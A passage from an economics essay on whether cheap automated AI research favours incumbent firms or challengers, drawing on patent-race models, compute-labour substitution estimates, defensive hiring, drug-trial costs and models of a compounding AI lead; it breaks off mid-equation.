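Gilbert explains that Arrow assumed a perfect patent, a process invention and a monopolist that faces no threat. Arrow's result does not always hold for new products. In *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, Moresi and Schwartz (2023) note that a monopolist may gain more than a challenger from adding a product that suits different tastes, such as a new flavour of a soft drink, but cannot gain more from adding one that is simply better than the old one, such as a stronger AI model or a more effective drug.

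Gilbert and Newbery reached the opposite conclusion from Arrow because the monopolist in their model knows that a challenger will get the patent if it does not. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) showed that uncertainty can reverse their result. If research may fail, the discovery may not come for a while, and the incumbent will keep earning its old profit until it does. The challenger has no such profit, so it has more reason to hurry.

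An invented example can connect the three results. An incumbent's business is worth $800 million if nobody makes a discovery and $1,000 million if the incumbent makes one. If a challenger makes a radical discovery, the old product becomes worthless and the challenger gets the full $1,000 million. If a challenger makes an incremental discovery, the old product still competes with the new one, so the challenger gets $600 million and the incumbent keeps $100 million. The table shows how much each firm gains, in millions of dollars, by making the discovery itself.

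| Chance that a challenger succeeds if the incumbent does not | Incumbent's gain, radical discovery | Incumbent's gain, incremental discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 280 | 270 |
| 50% | 600 | 550 |
| 90% | 920 | 830 |
| *Challenger's gain, whatever the chance* | *1,000* | *600* |

With no threat, the incumbent gains much less than a challenger would, as Arrow argued. The same is true when the threat is 10%, as Reinganum argued. Once the threat passes about 57%, the incumbent gains more than a challenger would from an incremental discovery, as Gilbert and Newbery predicted, but it never gains more from a radical one.

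Cheap research increases the threat to incumbents. If forty-five challengers each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, so the incumbent can't be complacent. It will compete hardest for incremental improvements, which usually have the clear goals and checkable answers that suit AI agents. It has slightly less reason to spend on a radical discovery than each of its forty-five challengers does.

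In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum extended the analysis to a sequence of innovations and found that each temporary monopolist soon loses its place to a more inventive challenger. Much depends on whether a firm's past research affects its chance of success today. In many models of patent races, including Reinganum's early ones, it does not. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* drops this assumption and finds that a follower gives up unless it can hope to jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. AI agents leave behind code, data and records of failed experiments that a firm can reuse, so past research probably does affect its chances. A challenger's best hope may be a new approach that makes the leader's past work useless.

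### Why established firms miss some innovations

An incumbent may badly want an innovation and still fail to make it. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the history of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. They found that established firms tended to introduce the major advances that built on their existing skills, while new firms tended to introduce "competence-destroying" advances, which made those skills obsolete.

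The companies that built steam locomotives knew a great deal about boilers, but that knowledge did not help them build diesels, and General Motors took much of the American market from them. General Motors was new to locomotives but already a large company, so a change that makes incumbents' expertise obsolete does not necessarily favour start-ups.

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained how established firms can stumble even when a product's parts stay much the same and only the way they fit together changes. They studied the makers of machines that print circuits on silicon, an industry in which Canon and Nikon overtook older firms. In the early 1970s, Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for machines that pressed a patterned mask against the silicon. It then added a setting that held the mask slightly above the surface, but customers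 rarely used it because the results were poor. Kasper blamed the way they were using the machine. When Canon launched a machine designed around the gap, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Kasper's engineers understood every part of Canon's machine. According to Henderson and Clark, a firm's knowledge of how a product's parts fit together becomes part of its routines, including which teams talk to each other and what engineers check. This saves time while the design is stable, but when the design changes, the firm may keep checking the wrong things without noticing.

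### Would AI researchers have the same blind spots?

Automated research should reduce the handicap that Tushman and Anderson described. A company of boiler experts cannot quickly become a company of diesel experts, but it could rent AI agents with expertise in both. This would help incumbents more than challengers, which have no obsolete skills to replace. Automated research may therefore remove one of the main reasons challengers won in the past.

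Henderson and Clark's problem is harder to solve by renting agents. Agents work on the problems people give them, often using the firm's own records and tests. If Kasper had asked agents to improve its machine's results on its usual tests, they might have improved everything except what mattered. An incumbent could avoid this by running a second group of agents with no access to its past designs, which would cost far less than a separate laboratory. Comparing the two groups' work would also be a good test of whether AI researchers inherit a firm's blind spots. But managers would still have to believe the second group's answer, and then sell a product that might ruin their existing business.

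Challengers may also share blind spots. The OECD warns that AI can make firms' output more alike, and start-ups that rent the same model and ask it similar questions may all pursue the same idea. The 90% chance that at least one of forty-five challengers succeeds assumes that their outcomes are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance falls to 5%.

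## The case that the effect depends on how far AI has spread and what it automates

The third position is that the same technology can help large firms at one stage and their challengers at another. It rests on several separate models rather than a founding one like Aghion and Howitt's. These models differ on whether the outcome depends on how many firms use AI, which part of research AI makes cheaper, or how evenly matched the firms were initially.

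### Large firms adopt first

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which a firm must pay a fixed cost to start using AI, such as the cost of retraining staff and reorganising production. At first, only the most productive firms, which are also the largest, sell enough to justify it. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it, cut their costs and gain market share. But the lower price also leads smaller firms to adopt it, and they win back some of that share. Concentration therefore rises while few firms use AI and falls once many do.

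Suppose a large firm sells 40 units, twelve small firms sell 5 each, and adopting AI raises any firm's sales by half. If only the large firm adopts, its market share grows from 40% to 50%. When six of the small firms follow, its share drops to 44%, and when all twelve have adopted, it returns to 40%. In this example, the small firms together regain only the share they lost.

Firooz and colleagues fitted their model to American data, including a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 18% of businesses used AI. In the model, the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. The economists conclude that further adoption should reduce concentration in the United States.

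The country is supposed to have moved only slightly past the peak, and the fitted model misses the survey figure by about the same amount, with only 15.2% of firms using AI. Firooz and colleagues also cite surveys in which about 70% of firms or more use AI. Fitting the model to one of those would probably move the peak.

Data on listed American firms only partly support the model. Between 2010 and 2018, concentration rose most in the industries where AI hiring grew most. If AI's share of job adverts grew by one standard deviation more in one industry than in another, the largest firm's share of industry sales rose by about eight percentage points more. In 2019–25 the difference was a tenth of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The link should be weak near the peak, but adoption rose quickly over the period and was still only 18% at the end. If the peak is at 15%, AI should have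 been raising concentration for most of those years, so something else may have weakened the link.

Even if concentration falls, customers may not benefit. In the model, when firms adopt AI because AI itself gets cheaper, average mark-ups continue to rise after concentration starts to fall, because adopters keep part of the cost saving. Mark-ups eventually fall only if adoption spreads because the fixed cost falls. In the data, mark-ups rose more in industries with faster growth in AI hiring, both before and after 2019.

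The model is also relevant to the argument that incumbents' data will protect them. When Firooz and colleagues let firms improve AI with their own data, of which large firms have more, concentration still rose and then fell. But they chose the strength of the data effect for illustration, and a stronger effect might change the result.

The model's main weakness here is its fixed set of firms, which use AI to make goods and never invent anything. It can show small firms narrowing the gap but not a new firm taking over. Applying it to automated research is an inference, although a fixed cost of adopting AI works much like the fixed cost of research in the earlier example, where the large firm gained first and the small firm joined in once that cost fell.

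### Whether AI is better at inventing products or improving them

In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) divide innovation between challengers, who do the research that creates new products, and incumbents, who do the development that improves existing ones. Film cameras, for example, went from simple boxes to sophisticated single-lens reflex models until there was little left to improve. The digital camera then gave engineers new things to improve, such as sensors and software.

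In the model, a new product starts out somewhat worse than the average one, and its maker improves it until the ideas run out, on average after a little over four years. The average product keeps getting better, so the firm then falls behind and eventually closes. A firm that still has ideas improves its product at a rate proportional to R/D, where R is the cost of inventing a new product and D is the cost of improving an existing one. A lower R slows improvement because cheaper invention attracts new firms until each can expect only to cover its costs, which leaves every firm with a smaller market and less reason to improve its product.

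Aghion and colleagues use the model to study subsidies and find that a 10% subsidy for development raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while the same subsidy for research lowers it by 0.43 points. They do not apply the model to automated research, but a fall in cost enters the equation the same way as a subsidy. The table is therefore an inference from their equations and calibration to American workplaces, and it assumes AI cuts costs by 20%.

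| What AI makes 20% cheaper | Growth in consumption per person | Firms closing each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| Development only | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| Research only | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Cheaper development helps incumbents that still have ideas but shortens the life of those that don't, because the average product improves faster. Cheaper research brings in more challengers, yet fewer firms close. In the 1992 model, by contrast, cheaper research made leaders lose their position sooner, because a new product took the whole market from the old one. Here, a new product joins the existing ones and makes everyone's share a little smaller.

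How unequal the surviving firms are in size depends on the quality of a challenger's first product, not on either cost. Aghion and colleagues put that quality at 87% of the average. If AI raised it to 95%, the largest 1% of firms in the model would have about 2% of sales instead of 5%. Helping start-ups launch better products might therefore reduce concentration more than helping them launch more products.

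So far AI agents do best on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, which describes development better than research. In this model, helping development more than research means faster growth and more turnover. But the model assumes that firms run out of ideas at a fixed rate, however quickly they use them up. With development 20% cheaper, firms improve their products 25% faster. If they also ran out of ideas 25% sooner, growth would rise only to about 2.4%.

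The division of labour between incumbents and entrants is also too simple. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that incumbents make breakthroughs too, and that Kodak developed the first digital camera. They also leave out the possibility that one firm's research helps others. Including it would make cheap research look better than it does in the table.

### Bolder or more cautious research

The kind of discovery challengers pursue matters as much as the number of challengers, because a radical discovery can wipe out an incumbent's business, while an incremental one usually doesn't. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask which kind automation encourages. In their model, every innovation combines two existing ideas. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine, but a successful combination is worth more. A successful innovator has a monopoly until somebody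 else succeeds.

Automation makes distant combinations easier relative to close ones. In the baseline version, each extra unit of distance cuts the rate of success by 63% if people do all the research and by 28% if AI does. But automation also makes research cheaper, so more firms do it and each monopoly ends sooner. This hurts distant combinations most, because each one opens up a new field and so attracts the researchers who will replace the winner.

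At first the greater ease matters more than the fear of quick replacement, and firms attempt bolder combinations as automation increases. Once AI does about 80% of research tasks, the fear matters more and firms become more cautious. With other plausible-looking numbers in the model, this shift comes at 25%. Bazzichi and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so neither figure is a forecast. The shift does not happen if distant discoveries create no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones do, or if researchers get in each other's way enough to slow discovery.

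An earlier version of the paper, dated March 2026, found that with full automation, firms would attempt only the smallest possible steps. This followed almost directly from the assumed formula for AI's usefulness, which included the human share of research tasks raised to a power and so equaled zero when people did none of the tasks. A later revision dropped the formula, and the current model does not predict this result.

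Incumbents can become less secure even as research becomes more cautious. In the model's baseline, the number of firms doing research keeps rising with automation, and knowledge grows faster even as each step gets smaller. Leaders lose their position more often, to products that are only slightly better. However, the model leaves out research by leaders. Incumbents have the strongest reason to pre-empt incremental discoveries, so a shift towards small steps could help them more than the model implies.

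Pehr-Johan Norbäck and Lars Persson (2023) also find that easier entry can reduce risk-taking in research. In *Why generative AI can make creative destruction more creative but less destructive*, they study incumbents that apply machine learning to data from their own operations. Challengers without access to that data find it harder to enter the market, so fewer of them displace an incumbent. But those that try take bigger risks, because modest improvements are no longer worth pursuing.

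For example, suppose a challenger can work on a modest product, with a 50% chance of success and a value of $20 million, or a radical one, with a 10% chance and a value of $80 million. If the project succeeds, the challenger must pay to enter the market. When entry costs $2 million, the modest project is worth $9 million on average and the radical one $7.8 million. If the incumbent's data advantage raises the entry cost to $15 million, those averages fall to $2.5 million and $6.5 million. The challenger then switches to the radical project, and its chance of reaching the market falls from 50% to 10%.

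Norbäck and Persson conclude that making incumbents' data generally available may not be the best policy, and that governments should also help entrepreneurs get machine-learning tools, for example through open-source projects. Their argument depends on incumbents' data adding to the cost of entry. If the data instead halved the value of both products, the challenger in the example would stay with the modest product. The argument also depends on investors accepting a 90% chance of failure.

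### Why the starting point matters

Automated research will reach some industries where rivals are nearly level and others where one firm is far ahead. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) explain why tougher competition could have opposite effects in the two cases.

Suppose each industry has two firms. If one is ahead, it earns $100 million and the laggard earns nothing. If they are level and compete gently, each earns $40 million, so getting ahead is worth $60 million and catching up is worth $40 million. If competition gets tougher and level firms earn only $10 million each, getting ahead is worth $90 million and catching up is worth $10 million. Level firms therefore innovate more and laggards less, like the strong and weak students in Aghion and Howitt's comparison.

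The overall effect depends on how many industries are level, which depends on competition. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and a bit more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, firms pull ahead quickly and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries have a discouraged laggard and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

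The 2005 study found this shape in the patents of 311 listed British firms from 1973 to 1994. Innovation was highest in industries where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, close to the typical level. The curve was steeper where firms were closer in productivity. To check that innovation was not changing competition, rather than the reverse, the economists used policy changes, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and found a similar curve.

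Later evidence is mixed. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", but that competition tends on average to increase innovation. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so their review is not independent. It includes an American study that found a negative relationship between competition and innovation, and a Spanish one that found a positive relationship. Gelman (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* and found that the curve survives but is sensitive to the assumption that it is the same for every industry.

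More recent studies suggest that the downward part of the curve, where more competition reduces innovation, applies less often. The Australian Treasury's *Competition and firms' innovation outcomes* (2026) found a decline only at relatively high levels of competition. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2025) confirmed the inverted U in a worldwide sample, but found that competition affects incumbents and new entrants differently. A single curve is therefore a poor way to predict how AI will affect any particular industry.

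The two-firm model is more useful for working out which way the effect might go. The leading AI developers were closely matched in 2024, when users only slightly preferred the best model to the fifth-best, so tougher competition should have made them innovate more. In an industry where one firm has a long lead, tougher competition could instead lead the others to stop trying to catch up. Closely matched firms may also not stay that way, because in both the model and the British data, more competition goes with a wider gap between leaders and followers.

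The model assumes that a leader can never be more than one step ahead. Whenever the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns to copy its previous technology, so the leader gains nothing from a second step and stops innovating. This assumption could hide the main danger of automated research because it rules out a compounding lead, in which being ahead speeds up further progress. Griffith and Van Reenen report that when the economist Aamir Hashmi allowed larger gaps, the relationship between competition and innovation could be positive, negative or an inverted U.

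### What the evidence has to decide

Economists in all three camps can agree that research labour is getting cheaper. They part on four questions of fact.

| Question | Large firms are entrenched | Challengers get in | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays scarce when research labour is cheap? | Compute, data, trials and customers, which incumbents already have | Little that a challenger cannot rent or buy | Whatever AI does not yet do well, which changes over time |
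| Does a lead compound? | Yes, because past research and better tools speed up the next discovery | No, because each discovery is a new race | Only until the current approach runs out of improvements |
| How fast do rivals catch up? | Too slowly to threaten the leader | Fast enough to keep each leader's reign short | Slowly while few firms use AI, then faster |
| What happens to a challenger with a better product? | An incumbent copies it or buys the firm | It replaces the incumbent | It replaces the incumbent if the product is radical enough |

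The answers affect one another. A compounding lead is worth little if rivals can copy each advance within weeks, and fast copying does not help a challenger that cannot afford the compute to use what it copies. The answers may also differ between industries. A drug company's discoveries do not improve the AI agents it rents, so leads could compound among AI developers but not among drug companies.

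## Which inputs stay scarce when research labour is cheap

When one input becomes cheap, the advantage passes to whoever owns the inputs it cannot replace. If flour became free, the bakeries with the most ovens would gain the most, because extra flour is useless without an oven. Cheap research labour likewise helps challengers where it can replace compute, trials or data, and helps incumbents where it can't.

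### How easily labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between research labour and compute is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads firms to use 2% more compute per researcher. If it is 0.5, they use 0.5% more. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

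Suppose two firms each have 100 units of automated labour, but one has 10 units of compute and the other has 1. If labour L and compute K have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a firm produces 2/(1/L + 1/K) units of research. The larger firm then produces 18.2 units and the smaller one 2.0, a ratio of about 9.2. At an elasticity of 2, output is ((√L + √K)/2)², and the larger firm produces only about 1.4 times as much as the smaller one. The table shows this ratio for different amounts of labour.

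| Labour at each firm | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.04 |

When labour is scarce, the larger firm's extra compute helps it most if compute can substitute for researchers. When labour is abundant, the extra compute helps most if the two are complements, because both firms soon have more researchers than their compute can keep busy, and the larger firm's lead approaches its tenfold advantage in compute. If they are substitutes, the smaller firm almost catches up.

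In the example, both firms have the same amount of labour, but AI researchers run on compute. If the firm with ten times the compute runs ten times as many agents, it produces ten times as much research whatever the elasticity, unless the extra agents duplicate each other's work. A high elasticity therefore helps only a challenger that can get about as much AI labour as the incumbent, which usually means one that can afford to rent it.

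It is unclear how much compute AI researchers use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took the rest. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1% or less, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it became.

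This compute could stay scarce no matter how capable the agents become. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that when AI learns to do more research tasks, a firm must spread the same compute over more of them. Only greater efficiency enlarges the automated workforce. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the work a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI has already mastered grows about 2.5-fold a year. Challengers and incumbents both benefit from that growth, so it doesn't remove the advantage of an incumbent with ten times as many chips.

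### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. They compared research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their estimate of 2.58 would make labour and compute strong substitutes, but it is based on only 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

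When they then allowed for larger models needing larger experiments, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both answers start from the fact that AI companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so the companies must have been using it in place of other inputs. But the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the price halves while a frontier model needs ten times as much compute, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. If companies spend a larger share of their budgets on compute even as experiments get more expensive, they probably can't replace it with other inputs.

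Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but if that version were correct, adding model size to the calculation should not have changed the result.

The second version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. The exact fraction would not matter if it stayed constant, because the estimate depends only on changes. But assuming a constant fraction means assuming that every company could always run the same number of frontier-scale experiments. The data then cannot show a company choosing more experiments over more staff, which is the choice the elasticity describes.

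Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the inputs are complements.

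In the meantime, economists use estimates from other settings. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and cites other models of AI and growth that use 0.5 to 0.67. These figures are based largely on how capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute used for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, cites an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. At 0.7, the larger firm in the example would produce about 6.5 times as much research as the smaller one. But the manufacturing estimate may not apply to research, because a researcher short of compute can think about which experiments to skip, an option that a factory worker without a machine lacks.

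How much compute a challenger needs for research depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Whitfill and Wu note that if a firm can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale as from a full-sized one, the compute for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand small experiments. A challenger could then do most of its research cheaply and save its money for one big training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge the evidence on compute to be mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but developers already extrapolate from very small ones, and further research could improve those extrapolations.

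### How much compute better judgement saves

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute this saves on eight AI research tasks. They compared 20 models with the best of at least two human experts on each task. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

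The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning that it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether AI labour can replace compute. When they made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38%, although the data do not rule out no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%. The extra thinking was not worth the money on these tasks, because the chip cost at most $100 per attempt. It would be well worth it if each experiment cost a million dollars and thinking longer saved a similar share of the compute.

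Labour and compute therefore seem to be substitutes at small scale. It is less clear that this holds for frontier models, which no one can develop on one chip, or for research without the quick, reliable scoring these tasks had. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with an invented component. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods, and challengers may need more than that to overtake a leader.

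Judgement can also be scarcer than compute. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents wrote research papers from experiments they had designed and run. Giving OpenAI's Codex agent more powerful chips did not consistently improve the papers, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experiment design was limiting the agent's work. A small firm with such an agent would gain more from a better model than from a larger data centre.

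Like other cheap research, rented judgement helps a challenger most when the problem it is trying to solve doesn't change. A start-up that needs ten chips for a year to solve such a problem could solve it on the same chips in about five months with a researcher 2.3 times as efficient.

### Hiring researchers to keep them from challengers

An incumbent can also make research labour scarce on purpose. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) describes how incumbents recruit researchers partly to push up wages, which makes research too expensive for some challengers.

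In their model, a challenger hires a researcher only if the chance of success multiplied by the prize at least equals the wage. Suppose the prize is $10 million after the cost of entering the market. At a wage of $200,000, a challenger needs at least a 2% chance of success. If the incumbent's hiring raises the wage to $300,000, the minimum rises to 3%, and challengers with a chance between 2% and 3% no longer hire.

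Defensive hiring raises the wage that both the incumbent and its challengers pay, which is why a dominant employer would normally hire fewer people to keep wages low. It is worth the extra cost when innovations are small, entering the market is expensive and many challengers are close to giving up. For a given profit, a smaller incumbent has more reason to hire defensively because it pays the higher wage to fewer people.

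The tactic works best when higher pay attracts few new researchers. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used American patents and their effect on share prices to estimate that a 1% rise in the value of patents in a field attracted 0.17% more inventors between 1970 and 1995, but only 0.07% more between 1996 and 2019. They suggest that growing specialisation has made it harder for inventors to change fields. In industries where incumbents spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared, incumbents survived longer and productivity grew more slowly. All three patterns were stronger where the supply of researchers responded less to pay.

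This fits defensive hiring, but a shortage of good ideas in an industry could produce similar patterns without anyone trying to block a rival. Incumbents may have to spend more on research just to keep improving, while potential challengers look elsewhere.

Defensive hiring should be pointless for work that rentable AI researchers can do, because a challenger can rent the same agents from the same supplier as the incumbent. In the model, the distortion disappears when the supply of researchers responds without limit to pay. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a firm could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking compute from other work, or within weeks by adding compute, whereas training people takes years.

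Incumbents may still have reason to hire exceptional researchers to keep them from rivals. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If weaker AI agents also can't replace such a researcher, however many are used, cheap agents could make him or her more valuable, since a good decision about what to study would direct far more work.

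An incumbent might instead buy up compute, as Korinek and Vipra think the leading AI developers have done. OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for its models is growing faster than capacity. Manufacturers can build more chip factories, but this takes time. Even a temporary shortage could be enough to protect an incumbent, because the patterns that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found depend on how researchers respond to pay in the short run, before more people have time to train for a well-paid field.

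Compute is harder to corner than specialised researchers. Only a few firms might want an expert in a certain kind of vaccine, but almost any industry can use AI chips. A drug company that tried to keep compute from its challengers would have to outbid the largest technology companies. Outside AI, cheap agents should therefore make it less effective for incumbents to hire researchers just to keep them from rivals, and buying up compute would not be a good substitute.

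A frontier developer could realistically buy up compute to keep it from challengers. This would be hard to detect, because a developer with more customers than it can serve has good reason to buy as many chips as it can anyway. A challenger that can't get chips is harmed just as much whether or not the incumbent meant to block it.

### Why cheaper discovery does not make drugs cheap

AI agents can suggest a promising molecule and plan its trials, but the drug must still be tested in patients. Suppose finding a candidate costs $5 million, testing it costs $100 million and one candidate in ten succeeds. Each successful drug then costs $1,050 million on average. If AI makes discovery free, the cost falls only to $1,000 million. If AI instead doubles the success rate, it falls to $525 million. Real companies drop many candidates before the most expensive trials, so the example exaggerates the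 cost of failure, but choosing better molecules would still save far more than finding them cheaply.

Learning to choose better molecules takes evidence from trials. Chan and colleagues note that agents working on AI can quickly test whether a change helps, while progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. Even in AI, a long training run can take three months or more, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however many agents are available. A company could finish sooner if it found an early sign that reliably predicted survival, but it would need to follow patients for years to show that the sign was reliable.

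Cheap discovery could even weaken the bargaining power of the challengers that specialise in it, although more of them would enter the industry. Suppose a large drug company can test only one new treatment for a disease. If one start-up has a suitable molecule, it can ask for a high price. If ten have equally good molecules, the company can make them compete on price and keep most of the profit, because it can run the trial.

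A start-up can avoid this by paying a contractor to run the trial. It then needs investors more than it needs a large drug company, and AI doesn't make $100 million easier to raise unless it makes success more likely. For a rare disease, money may not be enough. If only a few hundred people have the disease, every company with a promising molecule is looking for the same patients, and the one that already works with their doctors has an advantage.

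More physical steps follow the trials. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up vaccine design, but someone would still have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

A software start-up can often test a new product on real users the day it is built, whereas a drug trial can take five years. Cheap research labour should therefore help challengers more in software than in drugs, provided they can find users.

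### Data that come only from practice

Some knowledge does not exist until somebody does the work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI models become good at what they can practise, and that the internet rarely provides suitable practice. Most writing about a task describes it or gives advice, but does not record the steps somebody took or whether they worked. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself, and programmers share it on GitHub. Reed writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B", which is a round of start-up funding.

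Synthetic data can fill the gap in mathematics and coding, where models improve by making their own attempts and checking which ones succeed. Reed objects to relying on this elsewhere for two reasons. First, nobody can tell whether a model is improving without a trustworthy measure of success. Even in software, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Second, we cannot simulate information that nobody has yet. For example, a company learns what customers will pay for a new product only by offering it to them.

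Reed presents this as an argument, with few measurements. *TasteVal* offers a little evidence for the first objection. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data used to check progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the human experts to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores available. The model usually built its own test from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, but many business problems would have no such data.

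If Reed is right, automated research gives more power to firms that hold records of real work, such as a drug company's notes on why its molecules failed. An AI developer with better agents might still need to buy those records. Reed expects some developers to enter other industries to get the data, which would make them challengers with an unusually large supply of research labour.

AI developers already have data on their own research workflows. Chan and colleagues call this data "unmatched" and give it as one reason AI research may be automated before most other work. A new developer that rents an agent still won't have its rivals' records of failed training runs.

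A challenger elsewhere needs data to make a good product, but it needs a good product to attract the customers who provide the data. It can sometimes escape this circle by starting with a small group whose needs the incumbent ignores. The incumbent's records, like its other assets, are most useful for improving what it already sells. A chain of petrol stations may know a great deal about how long drivers spend buying fuel and snacks, but it could not have used that to work out where people would want to charge electric cars. The useful data on a new kind of product come from its customers, so whichever firm launches first can start collecting them first.

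## Whether a lead in automated research compounds or fades

A firm can use data from its early customers to stay ahead. AI developers may have a more direct way to do so, because their product also does their research. If better models speed up that research enough, a small lead will grow; otherwise, imitation and diminishing returns will erode it.

### How a lead feeds itself in the RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower that both have AI capable of any human job. Each is a bloc of countries. The central equation describes the gap in the quality of their AI:

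annual change in Δx = φ + λΔx + βΔz

Δx is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's AI quality to the follower's, so it is 0 when they are equal and about 0.7 when the leader's AI is twice as good. φ is a temporary head start, such as better laboratories, that fades after three months to two years. Δz is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI, up to the limit of their hardware, and β is how much the leader learns from that extra use.

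The coefficient λ measures how the gap affects its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying can offset. At −0.14, the gap halves every five years. At 0.5, it doubles every 1.4 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio of the leader's AI quality to the follower's. A leader whose AI is 20% better would be 44% ahead after 1.4 years and 107% ahead after 2.8.

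Once the head start has faded, the gap can still widen in three ways.

| Route | How the lead feeds itself | When the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving research | Better AI does better research on AI | λ is above zero |
| Learning from deployment | Better AI attracts more use, and use shows how to improve it | Quality and use reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up |
| Reinvested income | Higher income buys hardware, which allows more use and more learning | Investment and learning together outpace the follower's catch-up |

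Suppose the gaps in quality and use are the same size and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both still shrink by 10% a year. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year, even though the follower keeps copying.

In Sytsma's simulations, learning from deployment and reinvested income can sustain a lead only if β is above zero, meaning that the leader learns something from wide use that improves its AI. Sytsma varies β from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that there is no evidence to narrow the range.

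### Where the strength of self-improvement comes from

Sytsma lets λ vary from −0.30 to 0.50. The lower limit draws on studies of how quickly the results of research become obsolete. The upper limit has no historical precedent, so Sytsma builds it from four numbers:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year

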